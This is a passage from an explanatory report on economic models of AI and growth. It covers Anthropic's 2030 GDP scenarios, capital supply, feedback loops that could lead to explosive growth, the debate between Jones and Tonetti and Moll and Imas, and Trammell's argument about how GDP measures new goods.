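| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It was about 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so it would have to grow roughly threefold, ninefold or twentyfold in three and a half years.

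News reports often confuse these shares. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about 80 percent of cognitive work and does about 48 percent of it, but Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* says AI performs almost all knowledge work. "Almost all" fits only the automation share, which measures how often AI works alone when people use it.

The values for 2030 are assumptions, though some have a basis in data. An automation share of 50 percent is about what Anthropic sees in its chat product today, while 90 percent would mean that people routinely hand whole jobs to AI agents. For new tasks, Korinek and colleagues rely on a 2019 study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that new tasks for US workers roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987 but appeared only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. The modest scenario assumes the recent pattern continues, and the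 extreme scenario assumes no new tasks.

Other assumptions are the same in every scenario. GDP grows by 2 percent a year without AI, workers initially receive 60 percent of income, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. This elasticity also applies within a task. If AI reviews 40 percent of contracts, the other 60 percent can become a weak link, because a contract that AI reviews is a poor replacement for one that a lawyer reviews. Jones and Tonetti assume the opposite. Because the model treats the two kinds of review as poor substitutes, using AI more widely on the same tasks has the same effect as extending it to new ones. For example, raising diffusion from 40 to 60 percent does as much as raising the share of tasks affected from 30 to 45 percent.

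### Output in 2030

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous twelve months | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices, trillions | $33.5 | $34.1 | $36.3 | $44.4 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where visitors can change the inputs, gives the dollar figures for the three scenarios, and the no-AI figure follows from them. The modest gain equals about ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, growth in the final year is faster than the dot-com boom's peak of 4.7 percent in 1999.

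Korinek and colleagues chose the scenarios to span the published estimates. The modest scenario is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one is close to 2023 projections by banks and consultancies, and the extreme one resembles those in studies of artificial general intelligence. They also surveyed US adults, whose median answers imply a scenario close to the substantial one.

### Why GDP rises more than TFP

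In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3.1 percent and GDP by 8.3 percent. The table below uses the growth-accounting identity to split the GDP increase into contributions from TFP, capital and labour. It measures them in log points, so they add up, and weights capital and labour by the average of their income shares with and without AI.

| Contribution to GDP, log points | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
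|---|---|---|---|
| Higher TFP | 0.7 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| More capital | 0.9 | 5.4 | 21.2 |
| Higher unemployment | −0.1 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 8.0 | 29.1 |
| GDP gain in the model | 1.6 | 8.0 | 28.1 |

The sum is slightly too high in the extreme scenario, where average weights are only a rough guide. Extra capital contributes the most in every scenario.

Part of this happens because investment normally rises as an economy gets richer, and the rest comes from automation. Suppose the economy in the substantial scenario produces $100 of output, of which workers receive $60 and the owners of capital $40. AI does 12 percent of the workers' tasks, which used to cost $7.20. In three quarters of those, worth $5.40, it replaces the worker, and the firm pays for computers and software instead. AI does this work 36 percent more cheaply and firms buy 25 percent more of it, so they spend $4.31. Workers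 get $1.35 back from new tasks. The owners of capital end up with about $43 of every $100.

Capital's share has therefore grown by about 7 percent. If investors supply as much capital as firms want at the old price, GDP is also 10 percent larger. Firms would then use about 18 percent more capital than without AI (1.07 × 1.10 ≈ 1.18).

If AI only helped workers and never replaced them, the paper's simplified equations would give a GDP gain of about 5 percent, compared with about 9 percent in the substantial scenario before accounting for unemployment.

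### How much capital investors supply

Investors will supply that much capital only if they earn a higher return. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, which means the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in the price of using capital. Without AI, that price is 11.5 percent of the capital's value a year, of which 5 points cover wear and tear and 6.5 are the investor's return. In the substantial scenario, the return rises to 7.0 percent, which makes capital a little over 4 percent more expensive to use, and the capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger instead of 18 percent.

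In the extra-workers experiment, an elasticity of 3 would also give a result between the two columns: if AI doubled the workforce, GDP would rise by 81 percent, compared with 52 percent when capital is fixed and 100 percent when it grows in proportion to the workforce.

The elasticity of 3 is a judgement. Research by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo on how much wealth households hold at different returns implies an elasticity of about 6, but only after decades. Korinek and colleagues use half that, and acknowledge that 3 is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would produce. They chose a high value because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two.

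They therefore ran the two larger scenarios again with other values.

| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: extra capital | Substantial: GDP gain | Extreme: extra capital | Extreme: GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 56.3% | 32.4% |
| 6 | 15.7% | 9.1% | 67.1% | 37.2% |
| Unlimited supply at the old price | 18.2% | 10.0% | 82.2% | 43.3% |

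The TFP gain is nearly the same in every row, so capital supply alone can double the GDP gain in the extreme scenario. Over the six years from 2024, the extra growth ranges from 3.2 to 6.0 percentage points a year. If the capital stock did not respond at all, GDP in the substantial scenario would rise by only about 3 percent, roughly as much as TFP.

How fast wages adjust matters less. Slower pay cuts in cognitive jobs mean more layoffs and less output. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is 36.6 percent if wages adjust immediately and 29.2 percent if they take many years.

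The amounts of capital are easier to judge in dollars. The model's capital stock without AI is about 3.5 times GDP, or roughly $117 trillion in 2030. The substantial scenario adds about $16 trillion to that and the extreme one about $66 trillion, nearly all of it after mid-2026. This means extra investment of more than $4 trillion a year in the substantial scenario and some $18 trillion a year in the extreme one. US GDP is now a little over $30 trillion. The five largest builders of data centres expect to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*

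The investment needed in the substantial scenario would be extraordinary but perhaps possible, especially if foreign investors paid for part of it. The extreme scenario would take more than half of today's GDP every year, on top of normal investment. Even with an elasticity of 1, the extra capital would cost about $11 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues do not model saving, so their equations do not rule this out. The gain in the extreme scenario therefore looks too large for 2030, even if AI became as capable and as widely used as the scenario assumes. Falling chip prices could weaken this objection, since the same money would buy more computing power each year, but the model cannot capture this because it has only one kind of capital, which includes both data centres and warehouses.

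### An AI company's model

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the model describes, and two of the model's starting points, the share of tasks AI affects and the automation share, come from records of how people use Anthropic's products. In an opinion piece, Truthdig points out that the paper appeared two months before Anthropic's stock-market listing and argues that forecasts like the extreme scenario help keep money flowing into AI. Before the listing, Anthropic told investors that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth about $40 trillion a year.

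This is a good reason to check the inputs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, calls the paper valuable because it makes its assumptions explicit and lets readers change them. Acemoglu, whose own estimate is among the lowest, was one of 18 economists who commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

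Anthropic's interests may have more influence on which results it publicises. In October 2026 Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, said at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, in which people do not use AI on half of the affected tasks until mid-2029.

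A month earlier, Clark had described a different future in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). He expected AI to improve very fast but to spread more slowly than people think. In the model, this roughly corresponds to combining the extreme scenario's AI capability with the modest scenario's 20 percent diffusion, so that people use AI for 10 percent of all work. TFP then rises by about 4 percent instead of 13, and GDP rises by about 12 percent even if everyone who loses a job soon finds another. That leaves GDP much closer to its level in the substantial scenario than to $44 trillion.

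### What the model leaves out

Robots are the largest omission on the production side. AI affects only cognitive work in the model, so it can never reach more than 62 percent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not expect that limit to hold for much longer. They also leave out improvements in machines that were already doing their tasks before 2024, although Jones and Tonetti attribute most past TFP growth to better machines. Including robots or these improvements would probably raise the model's GDP.

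Weak demand could make output lower than the model predicts. As Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, explains, the model calculates how much the economy can produce but doesn't account for whether anyone can afford to buy it. If laid-off analysts stop eating out, restaurants lay off cooks, and output falls. Sufficient demand is also one of five conditions that Moll thinks explosive growth would require. Demand could instead raise output for a while, since building data centres creates jobs and orders before the data centres produce anything. The model leaves this out too, and several reviewers asked Anthropic to say so more clearly.

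The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and government responses such as retraining programmes or support for people who lose their jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* adds political obstacles to the list, including local opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. Any of these could delay the whole path by a year or more. In a scenario where most of the extra output comes in 2028 and 2029, a one-year delay would remove much of the gain by 2030.

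Research has only a small effect in the model. The research budget is a share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on research and finds new ideas faster. Even in the extreme scenario, this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because the benefits take decades to build up. Better research also never improves AI itself, because AI's capabilities and how much it saves on each task are fixed in advance. The modelers say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low, and more than one reviewer agreed. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would likely require AI systems that improve themselves, but the model has no equation for that process and instead includes its assumed results in the inputs for 2030.

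## When automation feeds back into growth

Korinek and colleagues' model of the United States ends at the start of 2030, while AI is still spreading quickly. If AI then stopped spreading and improving, GDP would stay higher than it would have been without AI, but growth would fall back towards 2 percent a year. For growth to stay high, some of the extra output has to be invested in more machines or in research that makes machines and workers more productive.

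### Reinvested output

Dividing a TFP gain by the labour share gives the long-run gain in GDP, because people reinvest part of the extra output. The same rule works for growth rates:

long-run growth of output per person = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

In the long run, the growth rate of output per person equals TFP growth divided by one minus the capital share. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.7 percent a year at a capital share of 0.4, by 2.2 percent at 0.55, and by 10 percent at 0.9. The extreme scenario for 2030 ends up at a share of 0.55. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 book chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones, takes this formula from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In that model the capital share reflects the share of tasks that machines do, so automation permanently raises the growth rate even if TFP grows no faster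 than before.

Growth would eventually approach 10 percent, but so slowly that this limit is a poor guide to 2040. Suppose the capital share jumped overnight from 0.4 to 0.9 in an economy with a constant workforce, where people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the capital stock starts at 3.5 years of output. Growth would be 2.9 percent in the first year, 3.9 percent after 20 years, 5.4 percent after 50 and only 7.3 percent after a century, because the capital stock takes that long to build up.

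The formula also fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks for at least 150 years, yet US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year throughout, and capital's share of income was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects. Automation gives capital more tasks, which raises its share. But automated goods become cheaper, and with an elasticity of substitution below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on them. In one of their simulations, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share at about a third, even though machines end up doing nearly all tasks.

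Charles Jones (2026) raises a more pessimistic possibility in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Growth might have slowed without electricity, engines and computers, and AI may simply be the latest invention to keep it at 2 percent. On either account, continued automation is a reason to expect faster growth only if it speeds up or extends to every task.

### Machines that build machines

If machines can do every task, the economy no longer needs workers to expand. The capital share is then one, the formula above divides by zero, and a simpler one replaces it:

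growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out or goes out of date each year. At 5 percent, the formula gives these growth rates:

| Saving rate | Capital stock, in years of output | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 2 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2 | 15.0 |

The first row is roughly today's economy. If machines replaced all workers but the saving rate and output per dollar of capital stayed the same, growth would be about 2 percent, as it is now. Double-digit growth requires people to save much more, capital to become much more productive, or some of both. Growth depends just as much on depreciation, and computers lose their value faster than warehouses do. With depreciation of 20 percent a year, the last row would show no growth unless newer chips produced much more per dollar.

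Machines also improve. If output per unit of capital rises every year, the rate of improvement adds directly to growth, and each year's saving buys more productive machines than the last. Starting from the first row of the table, improvement of 1 percent a year gives growth of 3.1 percent at first, and growth takes 67 years to reach 10 percent. Improvement of 10 percent a year, about what Jones and Tonetti estimate for machines in the computer industry, gives growth of 12 percent at first and 30 percent after 12 or 13 years.

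Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth speeds up without limit but stays finite in every year. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a certain date. Having machines build machines leads only to a Type I explosion, because a Type II explosion also requires research to speed up.

### Automated research

Ideas, such as a chip design or a better way to run a warehouse, differ from machines because any number of firms can use the same one at once. This makes research a powerful source of growth, but new ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use an estimate from a 2020 study by Bloom and co-authors, which amounts to

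growth of ideas = constant × research effort / (stock of ideas)³

Each time the stock of ideas doubles, it therefore takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate. If a country permanently doubled its research effort, ideas would grow twice as fast at first, but growth would then fade to its old rate, leaving the stock of ideas 26 percent larger than otherwise. Similarly, when some tasks still need people, a single wave of research automation raises the level of output but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

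Continued automation can raise growth for longer. As machines take over more research tasks, the same number of scientists can concentrate on the tasks that remain. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of scientists by 2.4 percent a year. Because ideas get harder to find, only a third of that increase carries through, which adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to the growth of ideas.

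If machines do much of the research, research effort also grows with the capital stock. New ideas then raise output, higher output allows more investment in machines, and the added machines produce more ideas.

### When the loop explodes

Aghion and colleagues worked out when this loop feeds on itself. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so that no task is a weak link. In slightly different notation, their test is

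feedback = (η × β) / ((1 − α) × h)

Here α is the share of ordinary production tasks that machines do, and β is the share of research tasks that they do. A 1 percent increase in ideas directly raises output by η percent, and it takes h percent more research to get 1 percent more ideas.

The formula follows one trip around the loop. If ideas increase by 1 percent, output at first rises by η percent. Once people have reinvested the gain, output and the capital stock are both up by η / (1 − α) percent. Machines do a share β of research, so research effort rises by β times as much, and dividing by h gives the next increase in ideas. If that increase is less than 1 percent, each round is smaller than the last and the process dies down. If it is more than 1 percent, each round is larger, and output becomes infinite by some date.

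| Production tasks automated | Research tasks automated | h | Feedback, with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 100% | 3 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 75% | 3 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 100% | 3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and co-authors estimate, automating all research would cause an explosion only if machines also did more than two thirds of everything else. The last row is an example from Aghion and colleagues in which ideas are much easier to find and automating half of all tasks is enough. Their original proof of the condition for an explosion contained a wrong step. In his notes on the chapter, Jones credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof and links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, so the condition stands.

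Similarly, the intelligence of an AI system that improves itself explodes only if each improvement speeds up its research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Even then, GDP may rise little, because producing most things takes physical work as well as thought. To raise GDP substantially, a superintelligent AI would have to raise productivity in physical tasks too, for example by inventing much better robots.

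In the model of Aghion and colleagues, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth explodes only when machines take over every task, because any task still done by humans holds back growth.

### Growth of 2.5 percent and growth without limit

Jones and Tonetti combine reinvestment, research and weak links in one model and use it to simulate the future. The model assumes that people invest a fixed 20 percent of output, that population grows by 1 percent a year, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. In one simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as in US private business since 1950. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

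Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti marked their March 2026 draft as preliminary, and the results have changed since. Jones showed higher figures in May, and the two released a new version in November.

| Result for income per person | March draft | May slides |
|---|---|---|
| Past patterns continue: growth in 2075 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Past patterns continue: level in 2060, compared with constant growth | +13% | +15% |
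| Economy like the computer industry: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Economy like the computer industry: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the March draft's computer-industry simulation, income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. That date is too early, because the simulation has income growing by more than 4 percent a year from its start in 2020, while actual US growth has stayed much closer to 2 percent. It is safer to count from whenever such an acceleration starts. Growth then reaches 10 to 13 percent after 20 years, and income becomes infinite after about 40.

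Jones and Tonetti calculate a feedback number like the one above for each simulation. It is 2.06 for the computer industry. When the number is about 2, the growth rate doubles each time income doubles. An economy growing by 4.2 percent a year would then double in 12 years, again in six and again in three, and its income would become infinite within 24 years. Their full model takes about 40 years because the last tasks done by humans slow growth.

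For past patterns the number is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. Growth then rises toward a ceiling of 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it barely increases this century. If the long-run capital share were 38 percent instead of 36, the number would pass 1 and the ceiling would disappear. With an elasticity of 0.5, the approximate formula gives about 1.3. Whether the economy explodes in the very long run is therefore much less certain than the slow growth before then.

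The outcome also depends on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks, which nobody can observe yet. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures, in which machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. If past patterns continue, the three futures look the same for the next 75 years.

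### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces much higher growth much sooner. In the result Harford quotes, growth may pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. The first part of the model converts spending on chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates total output, some of which is reinvested in AI.

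Epoch AI's model includes several constraints on growth. Building capital quickly costs extra, chips face energy and heat limits, and users can add a fixed input, such as land. The model also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which lowers its growth estimates.

Other choices in the model push growth up. An imaginary planner sets saving and investment to maximise consumption over time and, in the standard version, knows exactly how AI will develop. Real investors have to guess, and an optional part of the model lets uncertainty reduce their spending. Jones and Tonetti instead fix investment at 20 percent of output, however profitable AI becomes.

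An economy with 30 percent of its tasks automated could grow by 20 percent a year, but only briefly. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited AI labour on 30 percent of tasks raises output by 53 percent if capital is fixed, and by 104 percent if labour is the only input. At 20 percent a year, an economy would use up those gains in two to four years. Growth could stay that high only if AI kept taking over new tasks.

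### The speed of automation explains most of the gap

The two models measure automation differently, but a shortcut from Jones and Tonetti makes them roughly comparable. When the capital share is stable,

growth of output per person ≈ people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives the automation rate that each growth rate requires.

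| Growth of output per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time for human tasks to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% (US private business since 1950) | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 6.5% (computer industry) | 4.2% | 16.5 years |
| 10% | 6.7% | 10 years |
| 20% | 13.7% | 5 years |
| 30% | 20.7% | 3.4 years |

Actual growth since 1950 was lower than the first row because other influences on productivity reduced it by about 0.6 points a year.

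Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 20 percent growth if machines take over the remaining human work eight times as fast as they have since 1950. Weak links are therefore compatible with GATE-like growth, and the disagreement is mostly about how fast automation proceeds. A higher elasticity of substitution raises growth much less. At the historical automation rate, σ = 0.5 would give growth of 3.9 percent instead of 2.9.

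In tests by Mertens and colleagues, the share of text-based tasks on which AI gave unusable results halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which would be fast enough for 30 percent growth. But the table is based on how much work firms have actually handed over, including nursing and plumbing. The formula also assumes that firms have enough machines to do the work.

### The argument for explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti cite several papers, including a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, that raise the possibility of explosive growth, usually defined as about 30 percent a year or more, if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. The argument starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but not more workers. If a country doubles its factories and offices while its workforce stays the same, output less than doubles, so each further investment adds less output than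 the last.

AI that could do any job would remove that limit, because investment could then double the workforce as well as the buildings. With existing technology, doubling everything would double output. But it would also double research, and the better ideas would make all the machines more productive, so output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it would make growth speed up as the economy expands.

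Ideas getting harder to find would delay the explosion but not prevent it, because the result of the feedback formula grows without limit as α approaches 1, whatever the value of h. Growth could also be very fast before any explosion, since a firm can copy AI workers as quickly as it can get chips to run them, and rapid automation of human tasks raises output by itself.

Earlier machines always left essential tasks to people. The common objection that electricity and computers transformed the economy without speeding up growth is therefore weak when applied to AI that can do everything, but much stronger for AI that can do most things, because the tasks left to people would still be a bottleneck.

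*Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, makes a more general objection. Economists' simplifications do little harm in normal conditions but may become decisive when a model has to describe a very different economy. Infinite income is a clear sign that this has happened, since no real economy can have it. However, the objection applies equally to models that predict slow growth, since their constant elasticity is also a simplification.

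### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that an explosion is possible in theory. Their case against double-digit growth, on which they have bet money, covers only the next 10 to 15 years, and they offer no view on 2080 or 2100. They argue that such growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates.
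- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

For growth to reach 10 percent, the remaining human work has to halve about every ten years, four times as fast as it has since 1950. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, argues that this will happen. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical person's labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI that learns many kinds of task could have had much effect on them. He thinks robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering.

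This is the strongest reply to Moll and Imas on speed, because it gives a reason the historical trend would break. But it is a forecast about robots, and physical tasks have been slow to automate. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Even Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry simulation reaches only 6 to 7 percent growth after ten years.

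Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link. It would still matter for whatever is scarce next, and he expects energy to be one such limit. But an economy can build more power stations, so energy is a slower and less permanent limit than the number of people.

**Spending on automated goods.** Growth in real GDP is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. If output of automated goods grew by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, GDP growth would reach 10 percent only if at least 31 percent of spending went to automated goods. With an elasticity below one, that share shrinks as automated goods get cheaper.

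Imas, who also directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects much of the spending to move to a "relational sector", where customers pay partly because a person is involved, as with a ballet. In an interview with the two economists, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Dwarkesh Patel doubts that people serving other people can ever be a big part of the economy. He describes an economy in which machines build factories and do research, and nobody cares whether a person took part.

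Patel's point is stronger if people save a lot. Suppose they put 40 percent of output into new factories, data centres and power stations, and machines build all of it. If this investment grows by 30 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent, total growth is 12.6 percent. A preference for human services is therefore not enough to keep growth in single digits. Scarce physical inputs are a stronger constraint, because the machine economy also needs land, minerals and energy. Aghion and colleagues compare computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved modestly and is limited by the laws of physics.

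The usual answer to the worry about weak demand is that the income laid-off workers lose goes to the owners of the machines, who can spend it, invest it or pay it in taxes that governments pass on to others. Patel's interview covers why a collapse in demand is unlikely. This argument deals with a permanent shortage of buyers better than a temporary one, and a recession of two or three years would matter a great deal over a period of 10 to 15 years.

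Investment is the more serious difficulty. Suppose the capital stock has to grow by 20 percent a year while 5 percent of it wears out. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, investment would have to equal 87.5 percent of output. At a saving rate of 25 percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce 3.5 times as much as it does today. AI hardware may improve that quickly, but the houses, roads and factories that make up much of the capital stock probably won't. Investors would also have to commit most of this money before seeing returns.

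**No destructive incidents.** A single disaster lowers the level of output, and a fast-growing economy could make up a 5 percent loss within months. But this condition may still not be the least demanding of the five. Charles Jones explains that if the economy is only as strong as its weakest link, damage to one link can cause very large losses, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

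In the production function with σ = 0.3, losing most of an activity's output does far more harm than expanding it does good. Unlimited output of an activity that accounts for 2 percent of GDP, such as software, would raise GDP by 0.9 percent. Losing nine tenths of it, with no way to move people or machines to replace it, would cut GDP by about half. In practice people would find substitutes and repair the damage, so the loss would be smaller and short-lived. Still, if weak links hold back the gains from AI, they should also magnify the harm from attacks.

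One reason ideas get harder to find is that scientists now have to learn more before they reach the frontier of their field. AI could help with this by absorbing far more of what is already known than a person can. But as Aghion and colleagues point out, it can't help if the easy discoveries are running out.

Faster research could also weaken firms' incentive to fund it. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one comes along. If AI produced the next invention almost at once, the profit would vanish, and firms would stop paying for the steps that still need human researchers. Governments could fund those steps instead, as they already do for much basic science.

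Moll and Imas are probably wrong to treat this last condition as necessary. Under Jones and Tonetti's shortcut, growth passes 10 percent whenever machines take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, whether or not research has sped up. Existing AI methods, more computing power and better robots might sustain that pace for a decade. Explosive research matters more later, when machines have taken over most of the work and growth depends on how fast they improve.

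## What real GDP records and misses

Most growth models treat total output as a single good, so "GDP doubles" means that the economy produces twice as much of it. Statisticians instead have to combine haircuts, steel, software and everything else into one growth rate, and their method affects how much growth a new technology appears to produce.

### How statisticians chain growth

Statisticians estimate the quantity of each product by dividing the spending on it by a price index. They then weight each product's growth by its share of spending:

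real GDP growth = sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a product accounts for 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to real GDP growth. The spending shares change each year, and statisticians multiply the yearly growth factors together, so they call the series "chained".

Suppose people spend 1 percent of their money on a product whose quantity rises tenfold in a year. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so the product adds 2.3 percentage points to real GDP growth, about as much as the whole US economy normally grows. This holds only if the product keeps its 1 percent share, so its price must fall by 90 percent. If people have little use for ten times as much, the price falls further and the share shrinks. The table follows the product through three tenfold increases, with the quantity of everything else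 unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution with everything else | Points added in year 1 | Points added in year 2 | Points added in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 36.2 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output of the product rises a thousandfold and GDP rises by 1 percent.

The formula assumes that statisticians track prices and quantities continuously, but they measure them at intervals. If the product keeps its share, a tenfold rise in its quantity adds 9 points to growth at the first year's prices and 0.9 points at the second year's. US statisticians use a Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two growth factors. It gives 4.9 percent growth over the year if they compare the two years directly, and 2.5 percent if they compare each quarter with the one before. Ordinary products change too slowly for the interval to matter, but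 AI may change fast enough.

Measuring real GDP at fixed prices would be worse. In a comment on a blog post by Philip Trammell, Jess Riedel points out that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that factories now make almost a sextillion (10²¹) a year. At 1949 prices, a year's transistors would be worth about ten billion times current world GDP.

### Trammell's new-goods argument

Chaining avoids that absurdity, but under it a large technological advance can leave GDP growth unchanged or even lower it. Trammell (2025) gives an example in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*. An economy makes only one product, and its output grows by 2 percent a year. Then AI automates all production and makes a new product possible. For 14 years, productivity in making both products grows by 30 percent a year.

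People value each extra unit of the old product less than the one before, while every unit of the new product is worth the same. They already have enough of the old product that another unit is worth no more to them than a unit of the new one, so all the extra output goes into the new product. After 14 years they have 66 units of the new product for every unit of the old. Productivity in the new product then stops improving, while output of the old one starts growing by 100 percent a year. The old product accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100 / 67, or 1.5 percent.

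| Period | Growth of old product | Growth of new product | GDP growth | GDP growth if nobody had invented the new product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before full automation | 2% | not yet invented | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | none | from 0 to 66 units | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | none | 1.5% | 100% |

People are better off with the new product, yet GDP ends up growing more slowly than before automation.

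The example is less dramatic than its last row suggests, because GDP has already risen 67-fold by year 14, and AI's effect would be clear in the statistics. But *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes cases with no boom at all. In one, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent.

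GDP in that economy also depends on the order of events. Suppose quartets take half of all spending for 50 years and then disappear. Growth averages 3 percent over those years, so GDP rises about 4.5-fold, compared with 12-fold if there had never been any music. In both cases people end up with the same amount of food and nothing else, but GDP differs by a factor of more than two and a half.

These oddities disappear if everyone has the same tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. Growth models usually assume this, including those that use a constant elasticity of substitution, so they can't produce Trammell's result. But people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an economy whose only product is horses. More horses are better up to a point, but no number of them would let their owner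 live as well as a middle-class American does today. If the economy's GDP doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, its GDP could still overtake that of the United States.

In Trammell's example, machines make every product, but GDP still grows slowly because people have moved their spending to things that machines are slow to get better at making. The usual explanation for slow growth despite capable AI is instead that tasks only people can do hold back output.

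He gives two reasons why new products might improve more slowly than old ones. Researchers have to divide their effort among more products, and manufacturers learn by producing, but they make only small quantities of a product while it is new. Neither guarantees slower improvement, since semiconductors are a fairly recent invention and have improved much faster than musical performance, which is very old.

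### Objections in the discussion

Riedel objected that the result comes from people's tastes and has little to do with automation. If the new product had always been possible to make, growth would slow in the same way once people had enough of the old one, even without AI. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, in which slowly improving activities take up a growing share of spending. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide, because there is no particular reason to expect people's tastes to change when AI arrives.

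Trammell accepted calling this a Baumol effect, but he disagreed about the timing. The advances that automate existing work would probably also create products that nobody could have made otherwise, so automation and new products would tend to arrive together. An economy growing by 30 percent a year also soon becomes several orders of magnitude larger, so the shift in spending only has to happen at some point during that growth.

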